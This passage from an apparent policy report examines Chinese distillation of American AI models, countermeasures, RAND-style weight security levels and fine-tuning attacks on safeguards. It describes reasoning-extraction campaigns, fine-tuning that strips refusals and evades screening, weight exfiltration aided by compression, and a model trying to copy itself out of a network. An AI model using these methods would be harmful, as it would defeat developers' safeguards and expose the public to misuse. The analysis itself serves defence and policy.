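Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so 16 million exchanges would total 160 to 400 billion tokens. That total, for all three companies combined, would be 0.5% to 1.2% of the 33 trillion tokens used to pre-train DeepSeek-V4. It is large compared with fine-tuning data, though. Lambert's team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on about 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks a set ten times as large would be reasonable.

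The amount of new text may be much smaller, because an agent sends its whole session back to the model at every step. For example, if a session grows by 1,000 tokens at each of 50 steps, its exchanges average 25,500 tokens, at the top of Lambert's range. But the session contains only 50,000 tokens of new text, or 1,000 per exchange. At that rate, 16 million exchanges would contain 16 billion tokens of new text, slightly less than the Olmo 3 set.

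The September figures total about 190 million exchanges. The same calculation gives 190 billion tokens of new text, or 1.9 to 4.7 trillion with the repetition. Even 190 billion is far more than a typical fine-tuning set. But not all of this text was teaching material. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help build its training software.

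### How much of China's progress does it explain?

The three American agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. But scale shows how much effort the companies put in, not how much they gained. A company might spend heavily on distillation because it costs less than the alternatives, even if each exchange adds little.

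In February, the evidence about DeepSeek fit poorly with the agencies' view. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, pointed out that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet was one of China's strongest developers. Lambert thought 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. The 12.1 million exchanges from July weaken this argument for DeepSeek's future models, but they came too late to affect V4, which was already public. DeepSeek may have collected more exchanges than Anthropic noticed, or relied on other American models.

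Lambert's main argument is that distillation is most useful early in fine-tuning, to start a student off in an area where it has little experience. The developer then has to filter the data, generate more, and run a great deal of reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the student has to learn from its own attempts, because the aim is to make its successful behaviour more likely and its mistakes less likely. Another model can grade those attempts but can't make them. Lambert therefore expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance.

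Copying a stronger model is also harder than it sounds. Researchers have often found that training a student model on a particular teacher model's answers made the student worse, and that the best teacher was smaller than they expected, so a company that collects text from the top model may not get the best training data.

Fedasiuk agrees that distillation helps Chinese laboratories get their models to start reasoning, but credits DeepSeek-R1's efficiency mainly to a change in its reinforcement learning, and concludes that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress without ending it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that Chinese progress would not stop or slow substantially without access to the leading models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a cut-off would be a temporary setback, and that it would most hurt independent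 laboratories that lack the data of companies like Xiaomi or ByteDance.

CNAS gives the best reason to take distillation seriously anyway. Once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model's skills into its own model, others can freely distill from that model. A campaign that moves one company forward by a few months can therefore help several, without anyone querying the American model again.

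### What experiments show about transfer

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also published a comparison between copying a stronger model and reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's reasoning. The fine-tuned model scored 72.6% on problems from a difficult American mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead put the same starting model through large-scale reinforcement learning, it scored 47%. For a small model with a much stronger teacher, copying worked far better than reinforcement learning. The result is weaker evidence about a model like K3, which is already close to its teachers in ability.

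Anthropic tested how much a student model gains from the teacher's full reasoning. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning solved 80.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%, or 43 fewer problems. Hiding the full reasoning therefore reduces what a distiller gains, but the student trained on summaries still solved most of the problems.

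Anthropic's September report says distillation can also help a student model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. The safeguards don't transfer, because a distiller mostly saves useful answers and much of a hosted model's protection is in filters and account bans that run outside the model. Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise this finding, and Sokhansanj wants CAISI to measure both effects independently.

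The clearest case so far involves Zhipu's GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic, before the release Zhipu built hacking exercises from public records of software flaws, had another American company's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. Distillation very likely contributed to GLM-5.3's big improvement in hacking over GLM-5.2, but nobody outside Zhipu can say how much. The exercises would have worked just as well for reinforcement learning, with GLM-5.3 practising on them itself.

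### Spotting the distillers

A single request from a distiller can look harmless, as in Anthropic's example of a prompt that asks for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing help connect the accounts. The American agencies also recommend looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage.

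Banning accounts one at a time does little, because the proxy services replace them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to link accounts to a particular organisation so it can ban them together, and it asks suspicious customers for proof of identity. By October it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack, according to 许.

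Safeguards against misuse can also hinder distillation. Zhipu first tried to collect training data on hacking from Fable 5, but gave up because the model's filters blocked too much. Its staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and the other American model, which they thought had weaker safeguards, and got the data from those.

### Hiding the reasoning

American developers mostly hide a model's full reasoning because it is the most valuable part of the text. Claude's customers see a summary and receive the full reasoning only in encrypted form, which their software can send back at the next step but can't read. This also prevents honest customers from fully checking how the model reached an answer.

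Distillers found ways to make Claude print its hidden reasoning. Anthropic describes one laboratory that sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Nearly all failed, but the laboratory then ran a much larger campaign using the few techniques that worked.

Anthropic made several changes in response and described the results in October in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). One change stops customers from editing the earlier part of a conversation and then sending the encrypted reasoning back, which was a common way to expose that reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, this applies to everyone who uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 through the developer interface, but on some slightly older models it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August. On several models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked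 account, can now send it back, so distillers can't move saved sessions to a new account after a ban.

The company also improved its classifiers for detecting extraction attempts. These classifiers wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand. Accounts that keep trying get tighter limits, and since 24 September they have had to pay for blocked requests, which makes trying 12,000 techniques more expensive.

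Anthropic estimates that these measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. The estimate can only include extraction that Anthropic knows about, so it may miss distillers who fool the classifiers. The remaining data could still be useful. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so a 90% cut would leave about 300,000 a day and a 99% cut about 30,000. Lambert puts a typical fine-tuning set at around a million prompts, which would take between three days and five weeks to collect at those rates.

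Measures against copying can also burden honest developers. Many agents shorten or rewrite old parts of a conversation to save space, and their developers have to change the software or receive errors. They can drop the affected reasoning instead, but then the model may have to work things out again, which uses more tokens. With a million honest requests a day, a false-alarm rate just under one in a thousand would block almost 1,000 of them.

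Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. Other providers have the same financial incentive to keep such customers, and a distiller can move to whichever provider has the weakest defences. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes adversarial distillation from authorised distillation, so that member companies can act against the first without treating the second as suspect. Companies already share some signs of attack, and Sokhansanj suggests clearer antitrust guidance so that competitors can do this without legal risk.

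### Spoiling the answers

A provider can also give suspected distillers answers that are worse for training. The three American agencies recommend altering the answers subtly. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating, as the model writes, how much each possible next token would help a test student model learn, and steering the model away from the helpful ones. The text should still lead to a right answer while teaching less. Steering harder protects the model better but makes its answers less accurate.

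Giving suspected copiers slightly spoiled answers could do more damage than blocking them if the provider misidentifies a customer. A blocked customer knows about the mistake and can complain, whereas a hospital or engineering company that receives spoiled answers may rely on them. The agencies also say Chinese companies already test the quality of the text they collect to detect such countermeasures. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* found published Chinese research on making distillation harder to detect.

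### Is it theft?

American providers generally forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competing model, but they have rarely enforced this. Lambert, in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, knows of only one prominent case before the recent Chinese ones in which a provider restricted a company's account. Elon Musk testified this year that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally distill each other's models. A contract also does little to stop a customer who signed up under a false name from a country where the provider can't easily sue.

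Intellectual property law is poorly suited to preventing distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Sokhansanj rules out copyright in a model's answers because an AI system can't be an author. Patents don't help either, since distillation doesn't copy a patented implementation. Trade secret law protects only what the owner keeps secret, and anyone with an account can get ordinary answers.

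Sokhansanj made an exception for cases where distillers obtained a model's hidden reasoning in full, but in July saw no evidence that this had happened. Anthropic's September report says that Moonshot and DeepSeek obtained it in full. If Anthropic can prove this, the trade-secret claim becomes considerably stronger for the reasoning, but not for the visible answers.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, may fit better. The Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that the law covers entering parts of a computer system that are off limits, but not misusing information that a person is allowed to see. Breaking a provider's terms is therefore usually not enough to violate the law. But a distiller who returns under a false identity after a ban gets around an access control. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of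 people who had entered other people's details to get protected records from a public website. Prosecutors could still struggle to bring anyone from China to trial.

### Sanctions, and the trouble with a ban

The government can impose sanctions without winning in court, and Just Security proposes doing so in stages. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before sending them American goods or technology. An executive order would then stop American cloud companies from renting the three developers computers for training, and allow sanctions against the proxy services and individual staff. If the developers continued, the government would freeze their assets and bar Americans from dealing with them. China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has before.

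Zhipu's record suggests that the first stage would achieve little by itself. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu was still collecting Claude's answers through false accounts in the summer of 2026, and it later released the best open model for hacking. Measures against the proxy services might do more, since several distillers used the same ones. New services could replace them, but each would have to find customers and working payment cards.

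In April, a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorise sanctions for distillation. Fedasiuk wants the government to punish the fraud around distillation, but not the technique itself. Lambert goes further and would call the Chinese campaigns jailbreaking or abuse rather than distillation, because researchers and small companies everywhere rely on the technique and a vague law could deter them from using it. Lambert expects that Chinese laboratories would continue regardless.

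A ban on distillation would be very hard to enforce. Any customer with a legitimate reason to save a model's answers can later use them as training data or sell them to someone else, and the original request need not reveal this. It is also often unclear what would count as distillation. Lambert describes a developer who uses a GPT model to create examples for a small program that converts PDFs into text, runs that program on a huge number of documents, and trains a new model on the result. Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models. If one of those had earlier learned from Claude, a court would have to decide whether Nvidia had distilled Claude too.

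## Can the weights be kept from thieves?

Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets the exact model, while someone who distills it gets only an imitation. The thief can run it without filters or account bans, and the developer can't switch it off. Good security can probably keep the weights from most criminals. A leading state that made the theft a top priority would be much harder to stop, and the main project to develop security that could do so has a target date of 2028 or 2029.

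### Five grades of attacker, five levels of security

The usual scale for this kind of protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI developers, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. These range from ordinary break-ins using flawed software or stolen passwords to compromised suppliers, bribed employees and armed raids. Attackers have already used the great majority of them against real targets of some kind.

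The experts also estimated how likely each of the 38 methods was to work for five grades of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Eight were probably feasible only for the top two grades, mainly state-backed groups, so a company that prepares only for criminals may have no defence against them. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each grade of attacker. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

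| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Two-step login, regular software updates, records of who opened sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Tight limits on staff access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
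| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of the weights while chips are using them, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

A system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, but for SL5 someone could only "plausibly" claim this. SL2 doesn't cover the company's own staff, who are among the biggest risks at that level. Strength in one area also doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, protecting the main copy of the weights well achieves little if a second copy is on a badly protected server.

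The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that no more than a few dozen employees should have access to the weights, a limit others considered unnecessary or impractical. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

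### Why a big file is easier to guard

A leading model's weights take up far more space than most secrets, and this helps the defender. If the developer limits how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights, a thief needs a long time to get the whole file out:

time in seconds = 8 × file size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a 1.5-terabyte file, slightly smaller than the Kimi K3 download, in 3 hours and 20 minutes and be done before the morning shift arrives. At one megabit per second, the same theft would take about 139 days, which gives staff much longer to notice it. A speed limit built into the hardware also keeps working when nobody has noticed the intruder.

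Compression reduces this advantage, because the transfer time shrinks in proportion to the file. At one megabit per second, the 3-trillion-weight model from the earlier example would take 556 days to transfer at 16 bits per weight, but only 139 at 4 bits. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) concludes that compression can seriously weaken the protection that size gives, and suggests physically separating the servers that hold a language model from those that send images and other bulky output to users.

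The other difficulty is that a developer that sells access to a model has to let its answers out, and a popular service sends a lot of them. At about four bytes per token, one megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for roughly 600 agents that each write 50 tokens a second. The 230,000 such agents in the earlier example would send out about 46 megabytes of text a second, or 1.5 terabytes in about nine hours. A limit high enough to allow that traffic would delay a theft by hours instead of months.

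A busy service therefore has to check what data is leaving as well as how much. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the inference traffic itself. It also recommends simpler measures for the developer: setting quotas, accepting only fixed message formats, blocking any outgoing message that doesn't match a user's request, and verifying the identity of users.

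RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Each side could be right about a different kind of system, because a few hundred researchers can share a model behind a one-megabit limit but a mass-market service can't operate behind one.

### What SL5 would require

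Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned the top level into detailed requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, whose technical side includes about 100 people from AI developers, data-centre companies and government. Their first draft, dated March 2026, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It adds to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency, so that organisations already using the catalogue can see what is new.

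Under this design, the developer trains and runs its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the weights stay in more restricted areas called weight enclaves, where only tested and digitally signed software can run. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. To stay within the limit, the developer can process results inside and send out only what people need, such as a model's answer without its reasoning. The draft says the limit protects the weights only when they are much larger than the output, and that developers need other controls when they aren't.

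The buildings would follow American rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. They would have continuous walls, no windows unless safety rules require them, double-door entrances that admit only authorised people, and shielding against stray radio signals. Server racks in a weight enclave would need shielding that weakens such signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Wireless devices would be forbidden.

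AI chips would need their own protected memory and encryption keys, so that the weights stay safe even if an intruder controls the server around the chip. They would also need to encrypt the data they send each other and resist physical tampering. Current chips don't fully meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still depend on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and the security chip companies offer commercially doesn't cover physical attacks.

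Every job in the company would get one of five sensitivity levels, with stricter background checks and monitoring at each higher level. Only staff at the highest level could enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them would have to be in those areas at all times. Two people would also have to approve any important operation on the weights. A private company can't investigate its employees as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the company's own checks would be enough.

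A developer can't add most of this in an emergency. Suitable buildings take years to plan and construct, and chip companies have to design the security features before production starts. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The six-month target assumes the buildings, chips and vetting system already exist.

These restrictions are very inconvenient. Each enclave has to stay within one building, and anything too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The isolated network also has no publicly accessible parts, so under the current draft a developer couldn't sell the usual online access to a model inside it. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a model to be most valuable for AI research inside the company. The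 isolation would also help contain a model that tried to copy itself out of the network.

### How far have developers got?

In the May 2025 conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, with a few of the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower. Developers were not on course at the time to have SL5 available. The estimate comes from an outsider, though one who works closely with the developers' security teams, and it is now a year and a half old.

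Anthropic limits outgoing data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, which cites a document from the company. Hardware limits on outgoing data belong to SL4, but one such measure doesn't put a company at that level, because the levels are cumulative. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, which shows interest in the standard but not how much of it either company has adopted.

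An agreed standard would make either kind of claim easier for outsiders to test. NIST (2026) held a workshop in July with talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a framework from CAISI. It also invited comments until 25 September on preliminary guidance for securing AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

### What intruders have reached

RAND counted one clear leak of a leading model by 2024 and possibly a second, and the developers could not undo either. Its report cites news stories about Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

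Two incidents in the autumn of 2026 were less serious, and no evidence has emerged that either exposed weights. On 30 September, OpenAI discovered a hidden recording device in a conference room, and on 9 October the FBI arrested one of the company's engineers. The engineer was charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Radar Digital's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer over listening device in executive room* (2026) adds that the device's contents were encrypted, which makes it harder to establish what it recorded.

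Later in October, the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, during a test under the company's programme for outside researchers. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the weak points were in other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. The agents reached pay details, meeting transcripts and internal messages, including some about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of systems, but said they never reached weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

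The companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it ended the access the same day. It also says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and didn't disclose all its testing. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported another incident, in April 2026, in which a group gained access to the restricted Claude Mythos Preview and used it without authorisation. Anthropic told SiliconANGLE (2026) that it was investigating possible access through an outside contractor's systems and had no sign of any effect on its own systems. Despite the word "leaked" in the headline, this was a failure of the controls on hosted access. Anthropic could end the access by closing the route, which wouldn't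 work against someone who had copied the weights.

Much of this evidence comes from the companies, which have an interest in reassuring customers. Several of RAND's national security experts said that most of the sophisticated state attacks they knew about had never become public. The lack of a known theft from a leading developer's servers in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that none took place.

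### Secrets that fit in a conversation

The recorder and the internal messages point to another kind of secret, which is what a developer's staff know about which training methods work, which ones failed, and what the company plans to try next. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report from July, describes 44 ways such know-how can leak. Many involve people more than computers. For example, an employee may unintentionally reveal something important in casual conversation or a conference talk.

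Know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Limits on outgoing data hardly help, since some of the most valuable ideas take only a few lines of code. At a limit of one megabit per second, a page of text gets out in about a fortieth of a second. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

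The July report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to defend against the same five grades of attacker. The first two consist mostly of good ordinary security. ISL3 adds formal classification of secrets, divided networks and a programme against insider threats. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated buildings, intensive background checks, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. The main principle throughout is compartmentalisation, which means each person and computer system has only the part of a secret that the work requires.

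However, research suffers when people can't discuss their work. Thiergart thought the extreme separation used in American intelligence programmes would reduce AI developers' productivity too much. A company that thought attackers were more likely to go after its weights than its know-how could protect the weights at level 4 and the know-how at level 2.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. A rival that stole a full year's worth of this know-how could in principle get as much from its chips as if it had almost three times as many, but it would still have to train its own model. Control over the supply of chips therefore restrains someone who steals know-how more than someone who steals weights, who needs only enough chips to run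 them.

### Is it worth it if open weights arrive within months?

RAND sees no value in guarding individual copies of a model once its developer has published the weights. Guarding a closed model also matters less once another company releases a comparable open-weight model, because a criminal can download that one instead. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by three to seven months, so the weights of a newly released closed model lose much of their value to such a thief within a year.

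Security can still protect them for most of that time. In the file-transfer example, a thief limited to one megabit per second would need 139 days, which is within the range of the lag, so the transfer would finish at about the time a comparable open model came out. If a model's abilities will soon be public anyway, it may be enough to make stealing the weights take longer than waiting for an open model.

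Unreleased models need protection for longer, because a thief who stole a model months before its release would also gain those months of access. Outsiders can't distill a model they can't query, so if a developer kept a model entirely for its own research, theft might be the quickest way for a rival to get the same ability.

Thiergart argues that security would matter even if Chinese developers caught up and published everything, because attackers could still commit sabotage. Once AI systems do much of the research on their successors, an attacker could gain more by secretly damaging a rival's model or training data than by copying it. A developer that lost weeks then might never recover its position. The argument depends on a forecast of very rapid automated research, and Thiergart gives no example of such an attack. But access to an open model can't fully replace protection against sabotage,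 since an attacker could damage research and data that nobody has published.

The case for SL5 is therefore strongest for unreleased models that are far ahead of anything public and do important research inside the company. For a model on sale, SL3 or SL4 may be a better use of the money, because its developer has to keep it connected to customers and its lead will probably be short.

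## Can safeguards survive once users can retrain a model?

Refusals rarely survive once someone else can retrain the model, so anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights can usually make an unrestricted version. Leaving dangerous facts out of the training data works much better, at least in small models, but not for a skill like hacking, which draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. A provider that offers fine-tuning on its own servers keeps more control, because it can inspect the training examples and delete the retrained model.

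### How little retraining it takes

Fine-tuning takes very little computation compared with pre-training. The usual rule of thumb is that the computation needed to train a given model is proportional to the number of training tokens, so fine-tuning DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 300 million tokens would take about 1/110,000 of the operations used to pre-train it.

Fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals with very little data or money. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's hosted service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then complied with nearly any harmful request.

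One explanation is that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses what it already knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that describes the change as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay intact. A model that refuses questions about a poison still has whatever it learned about it, and a little more training can get the model to answer. Teaching a model something it never learned takes more data.

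Users can also damage safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests often missed the change. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service records could make the model refuse less without knowing it.

Hardware still limits who can retrain the largest models. Adjusting every weight takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the software stores several numbers for each one during training. For the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3, that is about 45 terabytes, or 20 servers with eight B300 chips each. At the November rental price, those servers would cost about $1,700 an hour. Some methods instead leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, which takes little more memory than running the model.

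Most people who want a model without refusals don't need to train one, because someone else already has. In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of models that people have deliberately stripped of their safeguards and shared on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights. Hundreds are versions of gpt-oss, the open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025.

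Some open-weight models have few refusals for retraining to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

### Fine-tuning on the provider's servers

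In hosted fine-tuning, a customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private copy of the model that the customer can use through an account. The provider can reject suspicious examples before training. After training, it can test whether the copy refuses harmful requests as often as the original did. It can also run its usual filters on the copy's inputs and outputs, and delete the copy if the customer misuses it.

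This screening did poorly in its best-known tests, which are now old. Qi and colleagues got their ten examples through in 2023. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on data designed to look harmless. The resulting model followed harmful instructions 99% of the time, and the method evaded data inspection, safety tests of the finished model, and filters on its inputs and outputs. Providers have had more than two years to improve the screening since then, but without newer public tests, outsiders can't tell how much better it has become.

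Screening, like detecting distillation, can fail because each item may look innocent even when the whole set is harmful. Testing the finished copy helps only if the provider's test requests resemble what the attacker will ask. If both checks miss the problem, staff may still notice the misuse later, because the attacker has to use the copy through an account on the provider's servers. Someone who retrains downloaded weights avoids all of these checks.

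### Leaving dangerous material out

Fine-tuning can easily bring back what a model learned earlier, so a developer can try to keep it from ever learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, is a detailed public test of this approach. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on all the data, and others on data with most of the text related to biological weapons removed.

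The filter first searched every document for a list of specialist terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it rated as dangerous. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the word search, about 8% of the pre-training documents.

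O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon maker would need. The original questions were too easy to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge.

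The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in about 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment to the weights). The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining throughout. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps.

That is a big improvement, but 10,000 steps is not much work. One such attack took 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost very roughly $100 to $150 to rent. It used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the model's original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

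They think good training text may be harder to get than computing time. The research dataset used in their attack and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. A dataset of truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise, although a state weapons programme would already employ people who have it. Filtering therefore gives the most protection against a person working alone. But that protection could disappear if anyone with the expertise retrained the model and published the result.

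Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. An agent that can search the web could find such passages itself. The team points out that a person could do the same search without the model, so the model might add little. But a strong model could help by explaining the passage and combining it with others.

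This weakness could be useful for a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and give the model access to it only for trusted users. Other customers who fine-tuned away the refusals would gain little, because the model itself wouldn't have the knowledge.

The experiment's main limitation is that its models were small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights, and the tested models were weak even for their size and had no training as chatbots or agents. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from general biology. The tests also measured only knowledge, while making a weapon requires practical laboratory skill too.

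### Training a model to resist retraining

Filtering has to happen before or during training, so developers want a method that protects a finished model. One candidate, circuit breaking, trains the model so that text on a forbidden topic produces scrambled internal signals, while other text produces the usual ones. A related method, latent adversarial training, disturbs the internal signals to push the model towards bad behaviour and trains it to behave well anyway. A third, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights to make the attacks less effective.

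These methods have done badly in later tests. According to O'Brien and colleagues, two other research groups found that TAR was poor at stopping fine-tuning attacks and made the model's writing and unrelated abilities noticeably worse. O'Brien and colleagues also surveyed the field and concluded that the best methods withstood only dozens or hundreds of training examples. This is partly because a defender can test only the attacks it has thought of, while an attacker can choose another one after the weights are public.

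*Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with circuit breaking directly:

| What the attacker does | Filtered model | Model with circuit breaking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tunes on ordinary encyclopaedia text | Knowledge stays missing | Protection quickly fails |
| Fine-tunes on 305 million tokens of relevant biology | Substantial resistance | Much less resistance |
| Puts the answer in the prompt | No protection | Model has trouble using the answer |
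| Fine-tunes and puts the answer in the prompt | No protection | No protection |

The result in the first row is the most damaging for circuit breaking, because the attacker needs no biology data. A business that fine-tunes the model for an innocent purpose could remove the protection without noticing.

Models with both methods resisted several kinds of attack better than models with either one. But the combination failed against someone who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the answer in the prompt. Teaching models false information about the dangerous topics added no convincing protection and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, perhaps because it made them more familiar with the subject.

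### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried data filtering on a leading model in October 2026. According to AsiaOne, the company wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would push hacking ability beyond that of the best existing models. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter article on the company's announcement, that the model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its training continued after K3. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

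Moonshot then compared the released model with a version it had trained without these cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. For each flaw, the model got the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to gain the ability to run any code it chose. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives the results for K3 and a rival open model.

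| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3, which would have been about 57 percentage points without them.

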